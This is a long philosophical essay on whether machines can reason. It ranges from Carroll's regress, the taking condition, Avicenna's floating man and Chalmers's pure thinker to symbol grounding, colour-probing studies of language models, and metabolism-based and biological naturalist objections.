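Even if a physical process can have one definite form, it may not be an inference, since states cause other states all the time. Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why adding premises is not enough to produce an inference. In the rain example, the Tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but he does not yet accept that the streets are wet. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if both of those things are true, the streets are wet. The Tortoise agrees and still draws no conclusion, and Achilles can keep adding premises forever with the same result. At some point a reasoner has to move from the premises to the conclusion, and believing that the conclusion follows is different from drawing it.

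The rain program takes a step of this kind. Its stored rule is only another sentence, and the program gets from one sentence to the next by comparing and copying, without needing a further sentence as an instruction to do so. This avoids the regress, but a stone rolling downhill avoids it too, so something else must distinguish inferring from being caused to change.

Boghossian (2014) proposes a "taking condition", which says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. The condition explains why the depressive who thinks of his own fun and then of the world's suffering has not inferred anything. It is harder to say what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, the Tortoise can have that belief and still not draw the conclusion. If it is following a rule, Boghossian sees another regress, because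 a thinker seems to need an inference to work out what the rule requires in each case. Kripke's sceptic can also ask which rule the thinker is following. The philosopher Alexander Miller replies that someone trained in a practice applies a rule directly, without an inference.

Crispin Wright (2012) considers whether processes in parts of a person, rather than things she does, could stop the regress. He agrees with Boghossian that they cannot if the taking condition stands, and concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, would drop it too, because he thinks it cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily suppose they gain by inference. Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), suggests a different test, which is whether an account of inference explains why it is absurd to say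 "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." This test keeps the most convincing part of Boghossian's condition, that a person cannot draw a conclusion while regarding the premises as irrelevant to it.

Whether a machine could meet the taking condition depends on how much taking involves. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend an undemanding version. They hold that the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like representations, guided by a rule built into the system's architecture, and that such a transition is enough for implicit taking. The rain program nearly qualifies, though its sentences may not represent anything. For explicit taking, they also require that the subject be disposed to endorse the transition, and the rain program has nothing corresponding to that disposition.

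Some programs come closer, such as a system the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, which records what each thing it accepts rests on. When it drops a premise, it also drops the conclusions that depended on it. The record can also list exceptions, so such a program could conclude that the street is wet, then withdraw the conclusion when given the information that the street has a roof. In a clear sense, it holds the conclusion because of the recorded support. But someone has to have listed roofs as an exception. A person who has never thought about the matter can see that a tarpaulin would make the same difference, and can explain why.

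A machine that could do this across many subjects, and changed its conclusions accordingly, would meet the taking condition on any reading that concerns how a thinker treats its reasons. Carroll's regress gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible, since people also have to draw conclusions from premises without a further premise. Boghossian would still ask whether anyone could hold the machine responsible for its conclusions. Ross would say that it only simulated taking, however well it performed, because his objection is that it is wholly physical.

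## The floating man and the pure thinker: reasoning without a body or senses

Ross objected to the machine because it is wholly physical. Critics of language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text, often object instead that the models have too little contact with the physical world to think about anything, since they have no body, eyes or ears. Philosophers asked whether thinking needs the senses long before computers existed, and some approached it by imagining a thinker with nothing to sense.

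### Avicenna's floating man

Avicenna (Ibn Sina), a Persian philosopher, described such a thinker around 1027 in a work on the soul. He asks the reader to imagine coming into existence all at once and fully formed, unable to see, hovering in air too still to feel, with no limb touching any other. Avicenna claims that this man would be sure that he existed, but would not affirm that he had hands, a heart or a brain, or that anything existed outside him.

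Many readers have compared this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, argue that Avicenna had a narrower aim. Aristotle had defined the soul by what it does for a living body, and Avicenna wanted to know whether a connection with a body is part of what the soul is. His test was whether someone can grasp a thing without thinking of the feature in question. One can understand what a triangle is without thinking of its sides as equal, so having equal sides is not part of what a triangle is. Likewise, the floating man grasps his soul without thinking of a body, so a connection with a body is not part of what the soul is.

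This looks like a fallacy. A person can know Darth Vader without knowing Anakin Skywalker, but it doesn't follow that they are two people. Adamson and Benevich answer that Avicenna had a theory of knowledge to support the inference. In his view, nobody grasps what a thing is without also grasping, at least tacitly, everything essential to it. Kaukua (2020), who gives the Darth Vader example in *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time*, thinks this defence assumes the floating man knows too much, because he knows that he exists but may not know what he is. Theologians of Avicenna's time would not have granted even that he knows he exists, because they held that nobody can be aware of himself without being somehow aware of his body.

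Even if the argument works, the floating man still has senses. Chalmers (2023) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that the man could see if nothing blocked his sight, and that his limbs could feel each other if they touched. He may also sense the position of his limbs, or picture things. At most, he shows that someone can think without using the senses he has. He also affirms only that he exists, which is a single thought, and reasoning needs at least one more that follows from it.

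### Aristotle, Aquinas and the angels

Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and in the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas defended this claim for human beings in their present life. He gives two reasons in *Whether the intellect can actually understand through the intelligible species*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae* (available on CCEL). First, damage to the bodily organs of imagination or memory can stop people from understanding things they already know, which would be odd if the intellect could work without images. Second, anyone who tries to understand something notices that they form images as examples.

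Both reasons concern people. As Chalmers notes, Aristotle and Aquinas allowed for non-human intellects that think without senses, which for Aquinas included God and the angels. According to Cory (2018), in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, an apple can act on a human intellect through the body, but it cannot act on an angel at all. Since angels cannot get their concepts from objects in this way, they have likenesses of natural things in them from the start.

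On the standard reading of Aquinas, angels understand in a single act what people have to piece together from propositions and arguments, because people can grasp so little at once. Cory thinks the difference goes deeper, and that human and angelic knowing are two kinds of mental state. But if the standard reading is right as far as it goes, an angel understands a great deal without reasoning, since it doesn't need to move from one content to another. A bodiless thinker that proves theorems step by step would be more like a human mind without senses than like an angel.

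### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers argues that a thinker of this kind is possible. He opposes what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which says that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. The thesis allows for someone who loses every sense in an accident and goes on thinking, because that person could once sense. Chalmers argues against the thesis as a claim about all possible thinkers but concedes that it may be true of actual humans. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention in this debate, was not born deaf and blind, and she could touch, smell and taste. He thinks a human born with no working senses at all would very likely never develop the ability to think. But this claim is about how people come to think, and it doesn't show that sensing is part of thinking itself.

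He defines sensing broadly. It includes taking in information from the environment, even without any experience, as well as sensory experience and picture-like representation. It also includes the bodily senses, but not a thinker's awareness of its own thoughts. A pure thinker is a being that can think but has never been able to sense in any of these ways and cannot form mental images.

1. We can conceive, at least at first sight, of a pure thinker, such as an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
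2. If we can conceive of something at first sight, it is possible unless there is a "defeater", meaning a reason to distrust either the conception or the step from conceiving to possibility.
3. None of the proposed defeaters is convincing.
4. Therefore pure thinkers are possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

Avicenna's interpreters disagree about a similar step. Adamson and Benevich take the floating man to be a real possibility, since God could create him. Kaukua doubts that Avicenna could have agreed, because Avicenna held that the world follows necessarily from God's essence and that God could not have made a different one. Chalmers's second premise is more cautious than simply inferring "it could happen" from "I can imagine it", because it allows later discoveries to overturn what we seem to conceive. For example, people who knew no chemistry could conceive of water without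 hydrogen, though such water is impossible.

### Schminking and the five defeaters

Something similar might happen with thinking. Scientists might discover that every clear case of thinking involves some underlying state, T, which requires the senses, and conclude that thinking is T, just as water is H2O. The AI system that seemed to be proving a theorem would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". A being that schminks lacks T but meets every condition for thinking that we could work out from the concept alone.

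Chalmers does not believe that the concept of thinking is tied so closely to human beings. If Martians did what thinkers do by different means, he would say that they think. Even if strictly speaking they only schminked, he would regard schminking as on a par with thinking. This seems right for reasoning. Suppose a schminker found a gap in its proof, worked out why the gap mattered and repaired it. Anyone who refused to call this reasoning could point to the system's inner workings, but not to anything wrong with what it did.

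Five theories of mind might supply T. Each has a strong version that applies to all thinking and a weak version that applies to some of it. Only the strong versions rule out pure thinkers.

| Theory | Strong claim, which Chalmers rejects | Weak claim, which he finds plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation is part of every concept | It is part of some concepts, such as red |
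| Externalism | Relations to the environment are part of every thought | They are part of some thoughts, such as thoughts about water |
| Extended mind | Active use of outside tools is part of all thinking | It is part of some thinking |
| Embodied mind | Bodily processes are part of all thinking | They are part of some thinking |
| Enactive mind | Physical action is part of all thinking | It is part of some thinking |

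Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz have defended strong concept empiricism, at least for humans. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against them. People seem to use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and in abstract subjects such as mathematics the evidence favours the non-sensory kind. Chalmers adds that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory basis.

Externalists often cite Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. When people there say "water", they are thinking about XYZ, even if everything inside their heads is the same as in ours. It is hard to tell a similar story about "two" or "plus". Tyler Burge argued that a person can have any concept, even "two", by relying on how other people use the word. But this doesn't show that everyone who has the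 concept must rely on other people for it.

Chalmers himself proposed the extended mind, with Andy Clark. Their argument compares processes outside the head with similar ones inside it, so it assumes that some thinking is not extended. Chalmers cites recent reviews against the strong embodied and enactive views, which the reviews find much less plausible than the weak versions. He suggests that arithmetic may require mental action, but not the ability to move a limb.

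These replies are brief, as he says himself, and someone may still discover a hidden essence that ties thinking to the senses. His second premise also puts the burden of proof on his opponents. The argument therefore gives good grounds for saying that nobody has shown the senses to be part of what thinking is, but weaker grounds for saying that they are not. It also does not address the claim that only living things think, since a living thing might have no senses.

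### What a pure thinker could think

The proof about primes is a good test because each step gives a reason for the next. Take any finite collection of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime in the collection leaves a remainder of one, so none of them divides it exactly. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so some prime is outside the collection. The proof does not depend on how anything looks, sounds or feels. Chalmers admits that geometry is a less clear case, because it may depend on spatial thinking.

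A pure thinker could also think "I think, therefore I am", since concepts such as self, thinking and "therefore" do not obviously come from the senses. The same seems true of object, cause, law and truth. With these concepts, it could form hypotheses about a world it had never encountered, for example that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that a certain law relates three unknown quantities. If it could observe its thoughts, it might develop a small empirical science to explain the patterns in them. If it could not, it could still do mathematics and speculate.

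A pure thinker could not fully grasp what red, loud or painful mean. It would be like Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It might have a theory of cycling but would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could not think of a cup as "this cup", because it never perceives one, and it could think about water only by description, such as the stuff with certain properties. It could have a mathematical conception of space, though perhaps not the one we get from perceiving things around us. It might understand time better, because it could notice that its thoughts come one after another. Chalmers concludes that, apart from what it knew of minds, it would mostly grasp how things are structured and related.

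Chalmers supposes that pure thinkers would be conscious and would at least experience thinking and reasoning. The philosopher Catherine Wilson predicts that souls that survive the body would be "numb and inert", and Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun. His case against the sense-thought thesis does not depend on pure thinkers being conscious. In a note, he says that they could exist even if all conscious experience were sensory, provided that a being with no conscious experience can think.

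### What language adds

Chalmers next imagines a pure thinker that can also understand and produce sentences, which it receives in digital form or by a kind of telepathy. This "pure thinker/talker" has much more to reason about. If it learns that Obama comes from Hawaii and became president of the United States in 2009, it can start to think about Obama himself, as people do who know him only from newspapers. A chain of speakers connects its use of the name to the man, and Chalmers thinks this connection is enough. In the same way, physically identical thinker/talkers on Earth and Twin Earth would be thinking about different liquids when they used the word "water". A thinker/talker could also learn history and scientific laws from what people told it, but it would still understand red only as Mary does in her black-and-white room, without having experienced the color.

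Language models resemble thinker/talkers. They are not pure thinkers, because Chalmers's broad definition of a sense includes text input. He argues only that having no senses beyond text does not prevent a model from thinking, not that models do think, and he leaves aside other objections, such as that models are not conscious or have no intention to communicate. In his slides for a debate the same year, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. Current models, he says, may have the behavior without the experience, and beyond that the question of whether they understand becomes, at some point, a question about words. His answer to it is "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

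### The case for grounding

A critic would object that the thinker/talker's words are assumed to have meaning, without an explanation of how they got it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the question of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts his comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters. Further definitions don't help, just as further premises did not help Carroll's Tortoise. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from sensory representations, and that the others can then build on these.

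The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn what the language means. More text would help it produce suitable strings of words but wouldn't connect any of them to the world. They therefore expected such a system to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, however fluent it was.

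Harnad's regress shows that symbols cannot all get their meaning from definitions, but it leaves open what else could supply it. A thinker may grasp "and" because of how it reasons, inferring "p" and "q" separately from "p and q", and inferring "p and q" from the two together. Chalmers takes roughly this view of structural concepts. For words like "water", *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that language models without bodies can meet the conditions for referring to things.

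The reply about "and" faces the same difficulty as the logic gate that could be computing either "and" or "or", and a pure thinker has no sensor to help settle which it is. Suppose that whenever it holds "p ∗ q", it also comes to hold "p". If holding a sentence means accepting it, "∗" could mean "and". If holding it means rejecting it, "∗" could mean "or", since anyone who rejects "p or q" must also reject "p". Behaviour helps to decide between these readings for people, because someone who accepts that it is raining takes an umbrella, but a pure thinker only thinks. Chalmers could reply that accepting something feels different from rejecting it, but this works only if the thinker is conscious. Otherwise, something else about how the thinker is organised would have to settle what its thoughts mean.

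Other critics hold that even abstract thought comes from bodily experience. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes one such view, conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people understand abstract matters by reusing their grasp of physical ones. For example, people say that Christmas is approaching, and they may use brain systems for space to think about time. English speakers call musical notes high or low, while Farsi speakers call them thin or thick, and there is evidence that the two groups also think about pitch differently. A proponent could say that even the proof about primes relies on experience of gathering things and sharing them out.

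People may well have acquired such concepts this way, but it would not follow that every thinker must do the same. The theory also has trouble with some human cases. Trott doubts that it covers words such as "fun" and "chance". He also mentions people with aphantasia, who understand language but cannot form mental images at will, although researchers have done little work on whether they use the senses in some other way to understand it.

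People born blind provide better evidence, because they can reason about something they have never sensed. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, which Trott describes, blind and sighted people answered questions about the colours of things. Sighted people agreed with one another more about the usual colours of things, but the two groups did equally well at judging how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both judged that two fire trucks would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not, and they gave similar reasons. Some blind participants thought that polar bears were black, reasoning that this would help the bears absorb heat in the cold. They were wrong about the fur, but the inference was reasonable. Blind people do have touch, hearing and a body, so they are not pure thinkers, and a defender of grounding can argue that their other senses give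 them a basis for reasoning that a text-only model lacks.

### What text-only models learn about colour and space

Language models let us test how much of the structure of sensory experience a system can pick up from words. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied five text-only models and one that also processes images. They gave the models descriptions of colours in several languages and recorded the models' internal states. They then used a standard map of how similar colours look to people to check whether descriptions of similar-looking colours produced similar states. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ranged from 0 to about 0.2. They were highest in the early and middle layers and fell towards the output. The states matched much better between languages, with scores of 0.15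 to 0.7.

The models had learned how people talk about colour, in a form that different languages partly share, but what they learned corresponded only weakly to how colours look. This result is less discouraging for text-only learning than it may seem. Some of the descriptions, such as "garden's darkest night", would not tell even a sighted reader the exact shade, and the match was better for a standard set of colour chips. At the layers where the match was best, the models classified colours with 96.7% accuracy. The text-only models were also small by current standards, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

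Earlier results were more favourable. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which the arrangement of colour words inside language models resembled human colour perception. It also cites later work in which text-only models came close to people's ratings of words on abstract properties but did worse on sensory and motor ones. Chalmers refers to older studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which suggest that models trained on text about spatial directions arrange those directions in nearly the same way as models that also process images.

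Adding images does not reliably help. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models trained on both images and text did about as well as, or worse than, their text-only counterparts on a test of sensory contrasts. BERT, an older text-only model, had the best overall accuracy, at 72.21%. This counts against the idea that images would supply what text-only models lack, though the models trained on images may make poor use of them.

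Even if a model's colour map matched a person's perfectly, that would not show that the model knew what red looks like, because Mary could learn the same map in her room. We could also infer little from a poor match about whether a model can follow a proof about primes.

It is also hard to say when a model senses something. An image file reaches a model as a string of numbers, and someone could write out the same information as text. Chalmers expects that a powerful model would handle both versions about equally well, so it is puzzling that one should count as seeing and the other as reading. He leaves the question open but tentatively leans towards thinking that a text-only model that processes such a description well might count as sensing too.

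## The living cell and the claim that reasoning needs metabolism

A bacterium has no eyes, ears or nerve cells, but it can sense sugar and swim towards it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes how *E. coli* does this in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). The cell compares the level of a chemical around it now with the level a few seconds earlier. It swims straight if conditions are improving, but if they are getting worse, it tumbles at random and sets off in a new direction. Repeating this tends to bring it to the sugar.

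A few lines of code could make the same comparison and steer a toy robot towards a lamp. But the bacterium will starve if it keeps failing, and nothing comparable happens to the toy. Some philosophers and biologists think mind begins with this difference, and a few conclude that a machine with nothing to lose cannot reason.

### How a cell keeps itself going

Metabolism is the chemical activity by which a living thing takes in materials and energy and uses them to maintain itself. In a cell, it happens in water at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. Godfrey-Smith says that water molecules hit each large molecule there trillions of times a second. The cell's working parts are too weak to overcome these collisions, so they work by nudging random motion in useful directions. Even the simplest known metabolisms involve many hundreds of chemicals.

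In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, for what they thought distinguishes living systems. By their definition, quoted in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026), an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. In a cell, for example, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for metabolism to continue. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. Computers do not produce themselves either.

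Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* explains that "in physical space" means a living system must have a metabolism, which a society, for instance, lacks. According to the same paper, the definition may not be sufficient, because Bénard cells, patterns of circulating liquid that can form in a pan heated from below, seem to satisfy it and are clearly not alive.

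### What is good or bad for a cell

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued from metabolism to value. Unlike a stone, which continues to exist by staying as it is, an organism has to keep replacing the matter it is made of. In a sentence that Seth uses as an epigraph, Jonas wrote, "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." Jonas thought that because an organism's existence depends on what it does, it has a concern in continuing to exist, so things can be good or bad for it.

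Evan Thompson developed this idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), using the example of a bacterium and sugar. Sugar is food for *E. coli* because the bacterium can live on it, not because of anything in the molecule's structure, and this was true before anyone was around to notice. Thompson defends life-mind continuity, the view that life and mind share a basic organisation, so that even a single cell makes rudimentary sense of its surroundings. He is an enactivist, meaning that he explains cognition through what a living thing does to stay alive.

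Autopoiesis alone does not explain how things can go better or worse for a cell, because a system either has it or lacks it, and every living cell has it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, argued in 2005 that the cell must also register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and change what it does. *E. coli* does something like this when it tumbles. A candle flame also keeps itself going by drawing up fuel, but it does not change what it does when wax runs low. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) follows Di Paolo and the psychologist Mark Bickhard in tracing norms to precariousness, meaning that the system will fall apart unless it keeps working to prevent this.

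The bacterium is a useful example for anyone troubled that the purpose of Ross's calculator depends on its users. It shows how a physical thing can have standards of success that nobody assigned to it, though it doesn't settle whether these are the kind of standards that reasoning needs.

### From staying alive to reasoning well

The argument that leads from the cell to reasoning has roughly these steps.

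1. A living thing has to maintain itself or die, so it can succeed or fail by norms of its own.
2. Reasoning also answers to norms, since an inference can be good or bad.
3. To reason, a thing must answer to these norms as its own, and not merely behave in a way that others can assess.
4. Only something that maintains itself has norms of its own. A machine's norms come from its makers.
5. Therefore a machine that does not maintain itself does not reason.

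*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports part of step 4. It argues that language models learn by imitating patterns in human text and cannot evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no purely computational process can have norms of its own, because an observer has to decide what is being computed. Chalmers's answer to Putnam's rock suggests that this claim overstates how much the observer decides, although cases like the logic gate leave some choice.

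The harder problem is that the norms in step 1 differ from those in step 2. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that it can hardly metabolise. By the standard of staying alive, this wastes effort. One could say, as Bickhard does of similar cases, that the cell has got something wrong about its surroundings. Perhaps this is an early form of error, but the cell hasn't drawn an invalid conclusion.

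The norms of good reasoning can also conflict with the norms of survival. Suppose two sailors are adrift on a raft. One correctly infers from the evidence that no ship is likely to pass, gives up hope and dies. The other reasons badly, expects a rescue every morning, and is still rowing when an unlikely ship appears. What is good for a living thing also depends on its kind, since oxygen keeps people alive but kills some bacteria, whereas a valid argument is valid for every reasoner.

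Even if good reasoning usually helps animals to survive, as a defender might plausibly reply, survival isn't part of what good reasoning is. That benefit may explain why reasoning evolved, but a mistake in the proof that two odd numbers have an even sum would still be a mistake if no one's life had ever depended on arithmetic.

Enactivists have a better answer, that survival is only the first norm. Di Paolo and others argue that habits also sustain themselves, because exercising a habit strengthens it. A habit can therefore flourish or break down even when the animal's life is not in danger. Shared human practices, such as arguing and proving, also have their own standards, and someone can hold to them even when doing so leads to her death. On this account, living matters because only a being to which something already matters can care whether it meets any further standard.

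This deals with the sailors, but it gives metabolism a much smaller role in the argument, because the standards of logic come from elsewhere and life contributes only the caring. If caring is a feeling, the real requirement is consciousness or emotion. If caring means sticking to a standard, for example by noticing and repairing a bad step, more argument is needed to show that only living things can do it. And if a habit can have norms because it keeps itself going, the important thing may be the self-sustaining pattern, whatever its chemistry. An enactivist can insist that the habit belongs to a living body that could die, but the habit's norms were supposed to be independent of that danger.

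Step 4 also confuses where a norm came from with whose norm it is. The student who proved the theorem about odd numbers learned the rules of arithmetic from her teachers. The rules are now hers in the sense that she uses them to correct her own work when no teacher is present, and could use them to find a mistake in the textbook. If a machine could use the rules its designer gave it to find a mistake in the designer's proof, the origin of those rules would not show that the machine was answering only to the designer.

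### Searle's room and simulated digestion

John Searle reached a similar conclusion about machines with a different argument, the Chinese Room thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines that he is in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters in an English rulebook, which tells him which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property of being about something.

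Suppose Searle is handed a question in Chinese asking whether the streets are wet, given that it rained last night, and the rulebook leads him to pass out the Chinese for "yes, unless they have a roof". He has reasoned about the rulebook, but not about streets. If he is alone in the room, nobody seems to have reasoned about streets. Searle meant his argument to cover cases like this. MIT course notes give his question as whether a program is by itself "constitutive of thinking", so his target is thought as well as consciousness.

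According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Similarly, a person can understand English even though no single nerve cell does. Searle ridiculed the idea that "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might understand Chinese, in a passage his critics discuss in The New York Review of Books. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter thought such phrases hide how enormous and complicated the rules would have to be.

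Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that he memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two sets of abilities that barely communicate. If someone asks him in Chinese to pass the salt, he can write a polite answer without reaching for the salt. He cannot say in English what the Chinese means, which shows that the English-speaking Searle doesn't understand it, but the defender never claimed that he did. The defender's response seems correct to me. It shows that "nothing understands" doesn't follow from "the man does not understand", but it gives no reason to believe that the system understands or infers.

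Searle called his view biological naturalism. He argued that brains cause minds much as stomachs cause digestion, and that even a molecule-by-molecule computer simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza. He held that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He allowed that an artificial brain could have those powers, so he did not restrict thinking to living things. He left it to scientists to find out what the powers are, so his argument does not identify metabolism as one of them.

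A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong essay, answers the slogan about digestion by noting that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculator adds and multiplies. Ross would deny that even a real calculator adds, but the reply still holds because the simulated calculator lacks nothing that the real one has. Seth, who sides with Searle about consciousness, agrees with the general principle that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if the thing is itself a computation. Digestion is not a computation, because it requires actual food.

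The slogan about pizza therefore can't show that machines do not reason, since it works only if reasoning is more like digestion than like calculation. Reasoning resembles calculation in one respect, which is that a simulation can produce a usable result. A mathematician can check and publish a proof that a simulated mathematician found, but no one can eat a simulated meal. Still, the proof is the content of reasoning, not the act, so someone could still think that inferring depends on a special power of brains. They would need to say what the power is and what it adds.

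### Consciousness in the recent debate

In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists Searle, Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block among prominent sceptics about conscious AI. These four differ more about reasoning.

Godfrey-Smith says that a system without a metabolism can genuinely remember and infer. He rejects Searle's view that an AI system only simulates these things, saying that its processing "is not fake, but it's different". His argument concerns subjective experience. He accepts a form of functionalism but thinks the functions that matter for experience may be very fine-grained. In a brain, for example, small molecules such as nitric oxide diffuse between nerve cells, blood vessels and other cells, so signalling and metabolism are hard to separate. A nerve cell's firing also varies when the same stimulus is repeated, while engineers design computer parts to change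 as little as possible through use. A silicon machine might therefore share a person's capacity to learn or decide, when that capacity is described broadly, but lack the detailed organisation behind human experience.

Godfrey-Smith therefore rejects a well-known argument of Chalmers's. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's nerve cells one by one with silicon devices that leave the person's behaviour unchanged, and finds it implausible that experience would fade during the process. Godfrey-Smith answers that the behaviour would change, at least in its fine details, because the devices would work differently inside. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, objects that Godfrey-Smith has not made sense of how life arises from physics, cognition from life, or experience from cognition with a metabolism. He blames this largely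 on the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. If he is right about the modules, metabolism may be easier to separate from information processing than Godfrey-Smith thinks.

Seth's biological naturalism differs from Searle's. He argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep it alive. Seth thinks moods and emotions are how this regulation feels. Every cell also regulates itself. One study he cites suggests that nerve cells sometimes fire to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the firing that carries a signal also helps keep the cell alive. He concludes that a brain has no clean division between a program and the material that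 runs it, and that a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some relevant sense.

The nerve cell example shows that signalling and survival are closely linked in brains, but not that signals elsewhere need the same link to work. Seth does not claim that they need it for reasoning. He counts reasoning as part of intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do, and he allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be actual intelligence. He says his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness. However, he leaves open that some forms of intelligence may be possible only in living things, and he mentions in a note that genuine understanding might need a body and an environment.

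Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that the usual claims about biology and consciousness tend not to settle whether AI could be conscious. For example, the claim that consciousness first arose in living things doesn't rule out its arising later in machines. Saad identifies a claim that would settle the matter, namely that, at least under the laws of nature, only things with biological states can be conscious, but evidence for this claim is much harder to find.

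Block asks in the title of a 2026 paper, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the biological processes that carry them out. Many theories of consciousness consider only the computations, and Block thinks they neglect the possibility that the biology is necessary too. A critic could redescribe the biology as more computation at a lower level. Block replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that is not computation. This is surely true, but it is also true of silicon, so he needs a reason to think one kind of bottom level matters and the other doesn't. He can't get that reason from the uncontested cases of consciousness alone, because they all have both the computations and the biology. His question, like Seth's, is about consciousness, not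 inference.

Even if these three are right that experience depends on life, a machine might still reason without experiencing it. Their view rules out machine reasoning only if reasoning needs consciousness. Searle defended a version of that claim in later work, arguing that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. A machine that could never be conscious would then have no beliefs to reason from. But this principle also excludes the unconscious inferences that Helmholtz proposed in vision, if they can never become conscious. Metabolism may therefore matter to reasoning through consciousness, but only if experience depends on life and reasoning needs consciousness, and both claims are disputed.

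### Machines that have to maintain themselves

An engineer could give the rain program something to lose by making a wrong answer cut off its power. Almost nobody would find this sufficient, because the engineer decides which answers are wrong and the program does nothing to produce or repair itself. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* gives a more favorable assessment of systems that track how far they are from a target and adjust, and of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as it acts. These have a continuing measure of their own success, even if people chose the target or the reward.

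Seth suggests that a robot that had to find energy and keep its structure intact would really regulate itself, but would not be autopoietic because it would not make its own parts. He thinks even synthetic organisms are not yet autopoietic systems of human design, because biologists have so far modified existing cells rather than making them from scratch. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* proposes a computational version of autopoiesis, but a pattern that renewed itself only within a program would not meet Maturana and Varela's condition about physical space.

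A system could maintain itself without having every other feature of living things. *Life as Plasmas* uses criteria from Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues (2004), who separate basic autonomy from open-ended evolution. A system with basic autonomy has an active boundary, a means of converting energy, and internal processes that keep regenerating the network that produces them. Open-ended evolution also requires records that the system can pass on. A machine could meet the criteria for basic autonomy without meeting those for open-ended evolution, and it would then have norms of its own in the sense of step 1. Godfrey-Smith and Seth also allow for such a machine, since neither ties life to particular chemical elements, though Godfrey-Smith expects that building one would require a different approach from familiar AI and robotics.

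Its makers would have designed it to need these things, so in one sense its norms would still come from them. If that meant the norms were not its own, the same would be true of a bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch, molecule for molecule like an ordinary *E. coli*. It is hard to believe that sugar would be good for the ordinary cell but not for the copy. So if designed norms can be a machine's own, the second half of step 4 is not an objection to machines in general.

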